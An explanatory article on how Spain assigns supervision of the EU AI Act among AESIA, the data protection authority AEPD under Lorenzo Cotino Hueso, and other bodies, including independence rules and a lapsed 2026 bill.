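# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso on AESIA and the supervision of the AI Act in Spain

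## The AI Act's supervisors, AESIA and Cotino's two roles

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso is a Spanish professor of constitutional law and, since February 2025, president of the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), Spain's independent data protection authority. As a scholar, he wrote at length about the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or RIA in Spanish texts). The Act applies directly in every member state, but national authorities chosen by each state do much of the enforcement. Before the Act was final, Spain set up the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), a state agency under the digital ministry, to enforce it. A bill that Congress published in June 2026 would put AESIA at the centre of the Spanish system. Cotino's writings and the AEPD's positions concern how much of this supervision should go to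 a ministerial agency and how much to independent bodies such as the AEPD.

### A law on the model of product safety

The Act sorts AI by risk. Article 5 bans some uses outright, known as prohibited practices. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet strict requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. A system is high-risk either because it forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because of its use, for instance in hiring, policing or border control (Annex III). Certain other systems are subject to transparency duties. General-purpose AI models, the large models underneath chatbots and similar tools, have separate rules.

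The AI Act's enforcement system draws on EU product safety law. Recital 9 of the Act, in the Spanish edition of the EU's official journal (DOUE's *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2024)), ties the rules on high-risk systems to the "new legislative framework", a group of EU acts on how products reach the market and who checks them there. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 74*, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance also covers AI systems, and every reference in it to a "product" includes them. The company that supplies a system must first show that the system meets the requirements, and public authorities then monitor the market.

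Three kinds of body do this work:

- A notified body is an organisation with official approval to assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale, where the law calls for an outside assessment. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently come into question for this.
- A notifying authority, by the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 70*, runs the procedures for assessing, designating and monitoring such organisations. It supervises the assessors and leaves the AI systems to others.
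- A market surveillance authority checks the systems themselves, and can inspect and sanction. Providers of high-risk systems must give it full access to their documentation and to the data they used for training, validation and testing. It can obtain source code only on a reasoned request, when it needs the code to judge conformity and other tests have run out or proved insufficient.

This model is limited because an AI system that helps to decide asylum claims may work exactly as its maker intended and still violate someone's rights, whereas a faulty lift endangers the people inside it in ways an engineer can test for. Anabel Arias of the Spanish consumer federation CECU made a related point in the infoLibre article *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (de la Serna, 2026). She said that the Act regulates a technology rather than providing a framework for protecting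 rights, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. The Act does not replace the GDPR, and under recital 10 the data protection authorities keep all their existing tasks and powers. A system that processes personal data can therefore have two supervisors, one for the AI Act and one for the GDPR, and most of the Spanish argument starts from that overlap.

### What the Act demands of national authorities

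The European Commission's *Article 70*, again a consolidated text, sets the general rule that each member state needs at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. These authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". One body may do both jobs. The state must provide adequate money, equipment and people, including enough permanent staff with a thorough grasp of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, and must review those needs every year. It must also name one market surveillance authority as the country's single point of contact for the Commission and the public.

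Under Article 74, the authority that already supervises a regulated product normally supervises the AI in it as well. Likewise, under Article 74(6), when a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the financial supervisor is the market surveillance authority. In both areas a state may choose another authority in appropriate circumstances, provided it ensures coordination.

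Article 74(8) is stricter. It covers the high-risk systems in Annex III used for law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes, along with biometric systems in those fields. For these systems, a state must designate either the data protection authorities or another authority under the conditions of Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Those conditions include complete independence, a ban on seeking or taking instructions, and safeguards on how members gain and lose office. The paragraph contains no derogation like the ones for products and finance. It also bars market surveillance from interfering with judicial authorities acting in their judicial capacity.

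The Act thus sets two standards of independence. Article 70 requires every authority to act impartially but does not prescribe an institutional form. Article 74(8) applies the much stricter standard of data protection law in areas where it is usually the state that uses AI on people. Its wording covers only high-risk systems, so it does not by itself determine who should supervise the bans in Article 5, even when the police are subject to them.

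Article 77 gives authorities that protect fundamental rights another way to get information about AI systems. The EU rewrote it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A body that enforces EU law on fundamental rights, as the AEPD does, can ask the market surveillance authority for any information or documentation that authority holds under the Act, if the body needs it for its own mandate. The market surveillance authority must grant access without undue delay, getting the material from the provider or user of the system where necessary. The two bodies must cooperate, and the rights body keeps any powers it already had to approach companies directly. The AEPD can therefore get information about AI systems that another authority supervises, but Article 77 does not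 let it sanction anyone under the AI Act.

### What belongs to the Commission

The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, so no Spanish authority supervises them. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, a wider exclusive remit over AI systems. The Office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, and systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. It therefore generally supervises a chatbot from the firm that trained the underlying model, while Spanish authorities still supervise a recruitment tool that a Spanish start-up builds on another company's model.

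The rule on company groups has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also supervise organisations that only use a system from an outside supplier. If a national authority suspects an infringement in an area the AI Office supervises, it can send a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. Other Spanish authorities would have to send such requests through Spain's single point of contact, which gives that role some practical importance.

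### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The Omnibus moved several of the dates. According to its recitals, it postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states were late in setting up their authorities.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on prohibited practices; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
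| General-purpose models; designation of national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties; market surveillance under Article 74 | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
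| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

In December 2026, a market surveillance authority has bans and transparency duties to enforce, but the main obligations for high-risk systems are still a year or more away. High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in service before the new rules apply have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner. Many of the police and border systems under Article 74(8) are probably in that group. The rule on who must supervise them is already in force, so the later deadline is no reason for Spain to put off designating a supervisor.

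### AESIA under its 2023 statute

The Spanish government created AESIA by a royal decree of 22 August 2023, ten months before the EU adopted the final Act. Spain's official gazette published the decree and the agency's statute as *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, 2023). The decree's preamble refers to the Commission's proposal, which would have required each state to select a "national supervisory authority", and presents the agency as a way to prepare for that requirement.

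AESIA is legally a state agency, a public body with its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy that carries out programmes within the government's policies. Its seat is the La Terraza building in A Coruña. It first belonged to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, through the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. According to AESIA's *Información Institucional*, it now belongs to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service, through the same State Secretariat.

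The state secretary for digitalisation and AI is automatically president of AESIA. The governing council has nine seats: the president, the agency's director, four representatives of the digital ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The digital ministry therefore holds five of the nine seats, not counting the director's. The minister appoints all the members except the president, who has the casting vote. The council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal, and the director must follow the ministry's guidelines in running the agency.

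The statute lists "technical independence" among the agency's principles and adds that AESIA acts with full autonomy in performing its functions. But it bases that independence on the staff's training, specialisation and professional ethics rather than on protection against instructions. AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) keeps almost the same definition and drops the word "technical", but a planning document cannot change the royal decree.

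AESIA supervises AI systems, and carries out inspections and imposes sanctions as EU law provides. It can issue binding reports on whether public administrations may continue to use an AI system. It also promotes test environments, voluntary certification, training and public-private partnerships, and is meant to stimulate the AI market. The health ministry, the medicines agency and the labour inspectorate keep their own powers. It is not unusual for a supervisor to support the industry it oversees, and the Act expects national authorities to offer guidance and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision. But the official who presides over AESIA also runs the government's policy on promoting AI.

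The AEPD, by contrast, is an independent administrative authority, a type of public body that Spanish law shields from government instructions. The government proposes its president, but a committee of Congress has to ratify the choice, by three fifths or, failing that, in a second vote by a simple majority that includes at least two parliamentary groups. The process is still political. At the ratification hearing (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025), the Vox deputy Carlos Flores Juberías recalled that the Supreme Court had struck down an earlier selection because the two main parties had made their preferred candidates known before it began. The previous director had stayed on for more than five years after her term ended. Once in office, however, the AEPD's president takes no orders from a minister. It is debatable whether AESIA, as set up by the 2023 statute, satisfies the looser wording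 of Article 70, and it is very hard to see how it could satisfy Article 74(8).

### Cotino before and after February 2025

Cotino holds a chair in constitutional law at the Universitat de València. He told the same hearing, on 19 February 2025, that he had worked in the field for almost thirty years and had written 205 articles and chapters and 14 books. He had also coordinated 26 collective works, the latest a treatise on the AI Act by 38 authors. Much of his work deals with public power and technology, including transparency, digital rights, and the use of AI by administrations and courts. By his own account, he had also spent more than seven years working on AI with the state secretariat whose head presides over AESIA, trying to put the regulation into practice.

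The government proposed Cotino on 4 February 2025, in an agreement that the BOE (2025) published two days later. The committee gave him 19 votes in favour, with 14 abstentions, which was short of three fifths but enough in the second round. The BOE's *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero* (2025) appointed him on 25 February.

The date matters because a president of the AEPD who argues that data protection authorities should supervise police AI has an interest in his agency's remit and budget, while a professor making the same legal argument has no institution of his own to benefit. But a wider remit could also hurt the agency, since new duties without new staff would add to its workload. At the hearing, Cotino said it had 248 staff and received 24,000 complaints a year, a figure growing by 40% annually.

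Not every AEPD document expresses Cotino's personal view. The agency's legal service issues reports on draft laws, such as report 0005/2026 on an earlier draft of the government's AI bill, and these state the agency's position. When a report agrees with something he published as a professor, that is evidence of continuity between his academic work and the agency's position, but it does not show that he wrote the passage or would have worded it the same way.

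When he spoke at the hearing, he was still a professor but was already asking for the job. He told the deputies that AESIA would not receive all the new supervisory functions, and that the AEPD would almost inevitably have to act on facial recognition, policing and borders.

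## Cotino's view of AI supervision and the place of data protection authorities

Before the hearing, Cotino had written about who should supervise AI in *Desentrañando el Reglamento de inteligencia artificial de la Unión Europea* (Cotino Hueso, 2024), a guide to the whole Act. The guide mostly describes the law, but his few brief judgments include a reservation about what the Act does for the people AI affects and a doubt about AESIA.

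### The AI Act as product law

Cotino, too, reads the Act as product safety law, a model he admits is not very familiar to lawyers in general. He notes that makers usually assess their own products and does not reject this approach. He considers it essential to build compliance into AI from the design stage, on the principle that prevention is better than cure.

Cotino's reservation concerns the people on whom an organisation uses the system. The Act mainly addresses providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system under their own authority), and he reports the criticism that it overlooks affected persons, who "are not even mentioned" in the text. That criticism is overstated. As his own footnote notes, Article 2 includes affected persons in the Act's scope, though no article defines them.

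Cotino makes a more substantial point about the Act's limited remedies for affected people. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed several rights for them, and the final Act kept weaker versions of two. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the complaint is only a request that the authority may consider in later work. Under the GDPR, an authority must deal with a complaint and tell the person the outcome. The second right, to an explanation of an individual decision, covers only certain high-risk systems. Cotino cites the jurist López-Tarruella, who thinks these provisions are closer to good intentions than to concrete measures and warns that complaints could get lost in the complex division of powers between market surveillance authorities.

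On this reading, a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool has more to gain from data protection law than from the AI Act. However, López-Tarruella's warning applies to any system with many supervisors, including one where the AEPD holds some of the powers.

### What Cotino wrote about AESIA

Cotino criticizes AESIA in only one sentence and a footnote of the guide. He credits Spain as a pioneer in creating the agency, but notes that the authorities must act independently and calls it "questionable" whether AESIA's rules allow this.

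In the footnote, Cotino explains that the statute's references to autonomy and technical independence seem insufficient to him because AESIA has an "evident lack of organic independence" that affects its functional independence. Organic independence concerns who appoints and commands a body, and functional independence concerns how freely it decides cases. His main evidence is that the statute expressly places the director under AESIA's president, the secretary of state, who holds a political office and carries out some of the agency's substantive functions.

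In the footnote, Cotino also makes the weaker argument that the law created AESIA as an ordinary public body and not as an "independent state agency". AESIA is a state agency, but it lacks the AEPD's status as an independent administrative authority. His point about the chain of command does not depend on this classification, since it rests on the statute's provisions.

When Cotino wrote this, he had no agency's interests to defend. His acknowledgements list research funding under an agreement with the state secretariat that oversees AESIA, so the criticism was hardly convenient for him. It is very brief and proposes neither a new statute for AESIA nor a transfer of its functions. *Aproximación y claves del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la Unión Europea* (Cotino Hueso, 2024) adapts the guide and appeared in an Argentine law journal in December 2024. It contains the same passage,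 so the two texts count as one statement.

Cotino Hueso leaves the choice of authorities fairly open. Each state can create new institutions or use existing ones, and he mentions the AEPD and, for AI in the courts, the governing council of the judiciary (CGPJ). For biometric identification by the police, in migration and in the courts, he writes that the data protection authorities will be the supervisors, with the AEPD competent in some cases. This summary omits the other high-risk systems in Article 74(8) and the option of choosing another, equally independent body. Such omissions are understandable in a guide of this kind, but the passage is poor support for the view that only the AEPD could supervise these systems.

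### Competence that follows the data

As president, Cotino has put more weight on what the AEPD can do without any powers under the AI Act. He set this out in a speech in the Canary Islands on 18 November 2025, *Protección de datos en IA. Nuevos problemas a resolver* (Cotino Hueso, 2025). The published text is a transcript revised with AI, so the exact wording may not be his. He acknowledged that the planned Spanish law still had to settle which authority would be competent for what, but said the AEPD had assumed that it was competent wherever an AI system processes personal data, whatever that law might provide. He added that the most sensitive systems, those with the greatest social or legal impact, usually process personal data.

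This position rests on a broad view of what data protection is for. Spain's Constitutional Court derived the right to data protection from Article 18 of the constitution, which protects privacy. In Cotino's account, that right has since become a way to protect other fundamental rights in the digital world. For instance, an authority that examines how a company uses applicants' data may also uncover discrimination. This view supports the strongest form of his case, which is that the AI Act offers affected people little that they can claim for themselves, while data protection law gives them rights and an independent authority that has to respond. Cotino made the first point as a professor and the second as president of Spain's data protection agency.

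The AEPD's claim of competence is legally sound, because the AI Act leaves data protection law intact and a Spanish statute cannot take away powers that an EU regulation gives the agency. But the claim only lets the AEPD apply data protection law, so a prohibited system that manipulates people without processing their data would remain outside its reach. The agency has been careful about this limit. In its September 2025 newsletter, *Boletín Informativo Nº37* (AEPD, 2025), it wrote that it could already act against AI processing, including by prohibited systems, in so far as this affects the right to data protection. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Agency guidance on its authority* (2025) dates the underlying statement to 15 July 2025, less than three weeks before the AI Act's rules on penalties took effect.

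The AEPD's competence would also shrink if the EU narrowed the concept of personal data. In the same speech, Cotino discussed a proposed GDPR reform that would revisit this concept. He said the rules would no longer apply to data that stopped counting as personal. He thought the proposal could provide legal certainty but also be controversial.

### A hiring tool under two laws

The same AI system can have two supervisors. Suppose a company buys a tool that reads CVs, scores the applicants and ranks them. Recruitment is listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so the tool is high-risk. Under the Act, its developer is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Under data protection law, the employer is the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, and the developer is normally a processor that acts on the employer's behalf.

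| | AI Act | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Manage risks, ensure data quality, document and secure the tool, design it for human oversight | Process applicants' data only on the employer's instructions |
| Employer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, inform workers and applicants | Have a legal basis, use only necessary data, inform applicants, assess the risks |
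| Supervisor | Market surveillance authority | AEPD |
| Possible orders | Correct the tool, restrict it or withdraw it from the market | Change the processing or stop it |
| Maximum fine for these duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| In force | From 2 December 2027 | Now |

The market surveillance authority deals mainly with the tool, and the AEPD with what a particular employer does with people's data. An order to withdraw the tool affects all the developer's customers, whereas an order to stop processing data binds the employer that receives it. A tool can meet all the AI Act's technical requirements while an employer uses it unlawfully, for example by relying on applicants' consent. Cotino Hueso pointed out that consent is often not a valid legal basis in employment.

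The two laws also differ in what they cover. Software that only converts CVs into a common format may not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, but it still processes every applicant's data. Cotino made the same general point in the Canary Islands when he said that many everyday uses of AI are not high-risk under the Act but can have effects that data protection law needs to address.

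He also described how a developer can come under the AEPD's direct supervision. In his example, a public body buys what looks like a simple CV filter, and the supplier then trains its model on the applicants' data. Cotino considered this unacceptable without a proper legal basis. By using the data for its own purposes, the supplier becomes a controller in its own right and is responsible for that processing.

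### When human oversight is real

Both laws require some human involvement, and Cotino has been most specific on this subject. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Cotino said that recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice had extended protection to decisions that rest substantially on automated processing, so letting a person make the final choice does not necessarily avoid the rule. He gave the example of a system that selects five CVs out of sixty before a recruiter chooses among the five. The recruiter makes the final decision, but the system has already excluded 55 people. In such cases he wants more transparency, explainable results, and oversight by a person with enough training to question them.

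According to the news report *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (apd.cat, 2026), Cotino told a meeting of privacy professionals in Madrid in May 2026 that AI would need more human control, but that much of this control would have to be automated because the scale of the task already exceeds human capacity. Ecija, the law firm that hosted the event, also reported that he expects work to combine people and intelligent systems (*The AEPD requests "clear" regulations on the use of personal data*, 2026). These remarks concern oversight within the organisations that use AI, not the work of public supervisors.

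The two positions are only partly compatible. If a recruiter relies on a second AI system to check the first, someone still has to judge whether the second one works. Cotino's example in the Canary Islands was deepfakes, which a person can hardly detect without technical help. He also suggested that it might be reasonable in some contexts to require people to justify departing from a system's recommendation, as officials must when they contradict a technical report. That could weaken the oversight he asks for, because a recruiter who has to give reasons only for disagreeing with the tool will probably agree with it more often.

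### What the AEPD already does

In September 2026 the AEPD dealt with a case very close to the example above. Its press note, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis* (AEPD, 2026), describes a warning to a company that was considering an AI tool for recruitment and internal mobility. The tool would analyse CVs, assign scores and possibly rank the candidates. The company had told its staff about the tool but had not started using it. The AEPD told the company to assess the risks, carry out a full impact assessment first if the processing could pose a high risk, and explain clearly to candidates what role the tool plays.

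The company replied that a person would make the final decision. According to El Derecho's *La AEPD recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en análisis de CV* (2026), the AEPD answered that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach their own decision. Whether the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions applies would depend on how the tool works and how much the person contributes in practice. Cotino had explained the same test ten months earlier with the example of the sixty CVs, and the agency has now stated it in an official act.

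On 6 October, the AEPD (2026) announced two further warnings, both to town councils planning AI video surveillance. One project includes facial detection or recognition. The other would let operators search for a person by clothing, hair, sex or age group, even starting from a photograph. The agency accepted that such systems can support public security, but reminded the councils that a technology's availability does not justify its use, and that they need a specific purpose and an analysis of necessity and proportionality. If a municipal police force used facial recognition to identify suspects, the system could come under Article 74(8) and would then also need a fully independent market surveillance authority.

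In all three cases the AEPD intervened before the processing began. The GDPR allows it to warn an organisation when planned processing may break the rules, so it did not have to wait for the AI Act's high-risk duties to apply. A warning is a mild measure, with no finding of infringement and no fine, and the press notes do not show whether the company or the councils changed their plans. The cases are good evidence that the AEPD can supervise AI under its existing powers, but weaker evidence of how effective this supervision is.

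### One authority for both laws?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, wanted to go further. In its *Declaración 3/2024 sobre el papel de las autoridades de protección de datos* (Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos, 2024), adopted in July 2024, it recommended that member states make these authorities the market surveillance authorities for all the systems in Article 74(8). It also asked states to consider doing so for the rest of Annex III, particularly in sectors where AI may affect people's rights over their data. It excluded sectors for which the Act prescribes the supervisor, such as finance. The Board also thought that a data protection authority with these powers should be the single point of contact.

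In Spain, this would have meant that the AEPD supervised hiring tools under both laws. Cotino Hueso made a narrower claim in the Canary Islands, where he based the agency's role only on the processing of personal data. In its report 0005/2026, the AEPD's legal service later addressed which AI Act powers the agency should receive.

The Board cites the authorities' experience with AI cases, their knowledge of data security and of risks to fundamental rights, and their complete independence. The independence argument resembles Cotino's footnote on AESIA, but it would support any fully independent body. The experience argument is more specific to data protection authorities, and it is stronger for areas such as hiring or policing than for areas such as machinery safety. The Board's recommendations call for some caution because they would give its own members more powers.

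The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has devoted a study to the authorities under the AI Act. In its introduction, Tatiana Bianca Vulpe and Daniel Duro Millan quote Ovid on laws that stop the strong from doing whatever they like, and call for rules that keep AI from violating fundamental rights. That starting point is closer to Cotino's broad view of data protection than to product safety. Supervision is also not simply split between AESIA and the AEPD, because APDCAT oversees data protection in the Catalan public sector. A Catalan town council that screens CVs with AI would generally answer to APDCAT rather than the AEPD.

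Companies can object that they may have to answer to two authorities about the same tool, prepare two sets of documents and risk contradictory orders. One authority can accept a tool while the other stops a particular employer from using it without any real contradiction, because the two decisions concern different things. But the authorities could still conflict over data. The AI Act requires training data that represent the people on whom an organisation will use the system, while the GDPR limits processing to necessary data. One authority might ask a developer to test its tool on more applicants' data, and the other might find the extra data excessive. Cotino argues that AI tends to improve with more data but that developers must still justify why they need them. This principle could guide the decision in such a case, but it does not determine which authority makes it.

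The European Data Protection Board calls for clear procedures between authorities to prevent inconsistent decisions, and refers to a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. The Court allowed a competition authority to examine whether a company complies with the GDPR, but required it to consult the data protection authorities and follow their decisions on the same conduct. A similar duty would help prevent inconsistent decisions about AI. Companies would still face the second procedure, although they could reuse some of the work. The Board expects a close link between the impact assessment under data protection law and the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires of public bodies and some companies.

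Giving both roles to the AEPD would reduce the number of authorities a company deals with, but both sets of duties would remain. Supervision would still be divided, since AI in medical devices or banking would normally keep its own supervisor. A single authority can also only save companies time if it has enough staff. The Board insists on additional staff and money for any data protection authority that takes on the AI Act. In the prologue to its *Memoria 2025*, the AEPD describes how AI and the growing number of EU regulations are widening its field of work. According to Cotino, the agency rejects more than 90% of complaints for lack of sufficient grounds, but its staff still have to examine them.

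## The government's 2026 bill, with AESIA at the centre

The Spanish government's 2026 bill divided supervision of the AI Act among six named national bodies, the regional data protection authorities and the authorities that already oversee regulated products, instead of giving both laws to one authority. It gave AESIA the largest share and anything left unassigned. The bill lapsed when the government dissolved parliament in October 2026, so the division never took effect, but it remains the most detailed official plan for AI supervision in Spain.

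### The case for sharing out the work

La Moncloa's slides on the bill, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, describe AESIA as the "árbitro", or arbiter, of a system that relies on existing sectoral authorities instead of a new network. The government's main reason was that AI systems are so diverse and complex that supervision had to be decentralised for each authority to have the necessary expertise (preamble to the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

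This argument is strong for regulated products and finance. A medical device authority already knows how a diagnostic device can harm a patient, and the Bank of Spain knows how lenders assess borrowers. AESIA would need years to build the same knowledge in every sector. The AI Act starts from the same premise. Companies would also keep the supervisors they already deal with.

Under the bill, AESIA would lend its technical staff to other authorities, represent Spain in Brussels and receive complaints under the AI Act through a single window. It would also be the default authority, so that unforeseen uses of AI would have a supervisor from the start.

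The division also takes account of the stricter standard of independence in Article 74(8) of the Act. Police and court systems go to the CGPJ and border systems to the data protection authorities, all of which are independent of the government. Most of AESIA's share falls only under the general rule in Article 70, which also requires independence but sets looser conditions. The AEPD, which is already short of staff to handle complaints, would not have to supervise AI in schools, power grids and hiring as well.

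### Who would supervise what

Article 5 of the bill divides the eight original bans in Article 5 of the AI Act as follows.

| AI Act | Prohibited practice | Supervisor under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | AESIA |
| 5(1)(b) | Harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation | AESIA |
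| 5(1)(c) | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | AESIA |
| 5(1)(d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | CGPJ |
| 5(1)(e) | Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images from the internet or CCTV | Data protection authorities |
| 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | AESIA |
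| 5(1)(g) | Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Data protection authorities |
| 5(1)(h) | Real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, outside narrow exceptions | CGPJ |

The bill assigns the CGPJ the two bans that mainly concern the police, and the data protection authorities two that concern faces and other biometric data. AESIA gets the rest. *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) describes a case that would fall to AESIA, in which a chatbot identifies users with a gambling addiction and uses subliminal techniques to draw them to a betting site. AESIA also gets the ban on emotion recognition at work, although that too involves biometric data, such as a person's face or voice.

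The two newer bans, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, are missing from this list. The EU agreed on them on 7 May 2026, less than three weeks before the cabinet approved the bill. Under Article 5.9, the cabinet could choose a supervisor for new bans, and AESIA would supervise them until it did. But Article 14 of the bill, which makes breaching the bans an offence, covers only letters (a) to (h), so without an amendment AESIA would have supervised the new bans with no matching offence in the bill.

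For high-risk systems and the remaining duties, the division is finer.

| Area | Supervisor under the bill |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | Data protection authorities; CGPJ for policing and the courts; AESIA for elections |
| Emotion recognition | AESIA; data protection authorities for migration and borders; CGPJ for policing and the courts |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment | AESIA |
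| Essential services, such as public benefits and emergency calls | AESIA, except for credit and insurance |
| Credit scoring | Bank of Spain or the securities regulator (CNMV), for the firms each supervises |
| Pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance | Directorate General for Insurance and Pension Funds |
| Law enforcement; administration of justice | CGPJ |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Data protection authorities |
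| Influencing elections and voters | AESIA, after a reform of its legal status |
| Regulated products in Annex I, section A | Existing product authorities; AESIA for radio equipment |
| Transparency duties and anything unassigned | AESIA |

AESIA would thus supervise the hiring tool from the earlier example under the AI Act, and the AEPD would do so under data protection law, while the labour inspectorate would keep its powers over working conditions. A default authority is useful in cases such as credit scoring. If a telephone company scores its customers' creditworthiness and neither the Bank of Spain nor the CNMV supervises the company, no specific rule in the bill covers the case, so AESIA is responsible for it.

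Elections are harder to reconcile with the AI Act because Article 74(8) also applies to them. The government therefore delayed AESIA's designation for elections until its new legal status took effect. Until then, AI systems used in elections would have had no designated supervisor, unless AESIA supervised them by default without the independence that the delay was meant to secure.

The bill makes the Directorate General for Artificial Intelligence the notifying authority for Annex III systems, so it would approve the outside assessors. The directorate belongs to the State Secretariat whose head presides over AESIA, the default supervisor, and would propose to the cabinet who should supervise any new area. Supervision is therefore less decentralised than the number of authorities suggests, because one part of the digital ministry would hold all these roles.

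### Facial recognition in a shop, at a border and by the police

If a supermarket installs a camera at its entrance to compare every face with photographs of people it has banned for stealing, it is using remote biometric identification. The bill assigns supervision of such systems to the data protection authorities. For a private shop, that means the AEPD, which would also decide whether data protection law allows the system. A single agency would then apply both the AI Act and data protection law, as the European Data Protection Board wanted.

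If the supermarket also uses the camera to read its customers' moods, AESIA becomes the market surveillance authority for that function. Reading the cashiers' moods probably breaks the ban in Article 5(1)(f), which AESIA would also enforce. A door lock that only checks whether an employee is who they claim to be does not count as high-risk biometric identification under the AI Act.

A border camera that picks out people previously refused entry comes under the AEPD. So does a border system that claims to detect travellers' emotions, although AESIA would supervise the same software in a shop. A gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their passport is again outside the high-risk rules.

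The CGPJ would take over supervision when the police use facial recognition to find a suspect, whether they scan a crowd in real time or search recorded footage afterwards. Article 5(1)(h) bans real-time scanning unless the operation meets one of its exceptions. Systems used to search recorded footage are high-risk, and the police may need authorisation for the search. The CGPJ would also have been the market surveillance authority for a town council whose local police used AI video surveillance to identify suspects, while the AEPD could still issue warnings under data protection law, like those of October 2026.

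The supervisor thus depends on the purpose. In an airport arrivals hall, the same camera could help officers refuse someone entry, which the AEPD would supervise, and help them find a robber, which the CGPJ would supervise. The bill does not explain how to divide supervision of a system used continuously for both.

The argument from expertise is also weakest for the CGPJ. It governs judges, and its strength is its independence from the government rather than any knowledge of face-matching software. Under Article 4 of the bill, in line with the AI Act, the supervisor acts as the notified body when a biometric system for the police or the immigration authorities needs an outside assessment. The CGPJ would therefore have to test such systems before the police could use them, and would probably need engineers from AESIA to do it.

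Neither the CGPJ nor the AEPD could fine a public body. Under Article 39 of the bill, the supervisor would instead declare the infringement, reprimand the body and order corrective measures. A supermarket could therefore face a heavy fine for misusing facial recognition, while the police could not. The AI Act lets member states exempt public bodies from fines.

### How the authorities would work together

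The bill's main tool for overlapping cases is a compulsory opinion. Under Article 5.11, a market surveillance authority whose decision may affect the interests or powers of another must ask for that authority's opinion before deciding. The other authority has ten working days to reply. In the airport example, the AEPD would have to consult the CGPJ before stopping the camera. AESIA would have to consult the AEPD before telling the developer of a hiring tool to test it on more applicants' data.

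Ten working days is short for a technical file. More importantly, the opinion does not bind the authority that requests it, since opinions under Spanish administrative law are binding only if a rule makes them so. The duty in the Meta judgment was stronger, because it bound the competition authority to what the data protection authorities had decided. The bill would have made the authorities consult each other, but it has no procedure for settling disagreements.

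A joint commission of all the market surveillance authorities, including regional ones, would exchange information and good practice. AESIA would chair it and run its secretariat. The State Secretariat for Security would take part when the commission discussed matters such as terrorism or organised crime. The commission's decisions would not bind the CGPJ or independent administrative authorities such as the AEPD, and it would seek consensus among the other authorities on a common approach. "Arbiter" overstates AESIA's role, because it could convene and advise the other authorities but no article lets it decide a dispute between them.

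AESIA could also give other authorities technical assistance, including help with processing cases, if both sides first signed an agreement. Its help could not affect the other authority's independence or specialisation. If a product authority reports that it lacks the staff, money or technical means to supervise AI, AESIA takes over inspections and sanctions until that authority declares itself ready. This is a sensible safeguard for a small authority that suddenly has to assess machine learning. But AESIA cannot step in on its own initiative, and an authority that overestimates its abilities may never report a problem. The takeover rule does not cover the CGPJ, the AEPD or the financial supervisors.

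The single window is probably the most useful tool for the public. Anyone could send AESIA a complaint about a breach of the AI Act, and AESIA would have ten working days to forward it to the competent authority. This partly addresses López-Tarruella's worry that complaints would get lost among the supervisors. Complainants would have few rights once the authority received their complaint. It would have to give reasons if it closed the file, but they would not become parties to any penalty proceedings. A rejected job applicant who also wanted to rely on data protection law would have to complain to the AEPD separately.

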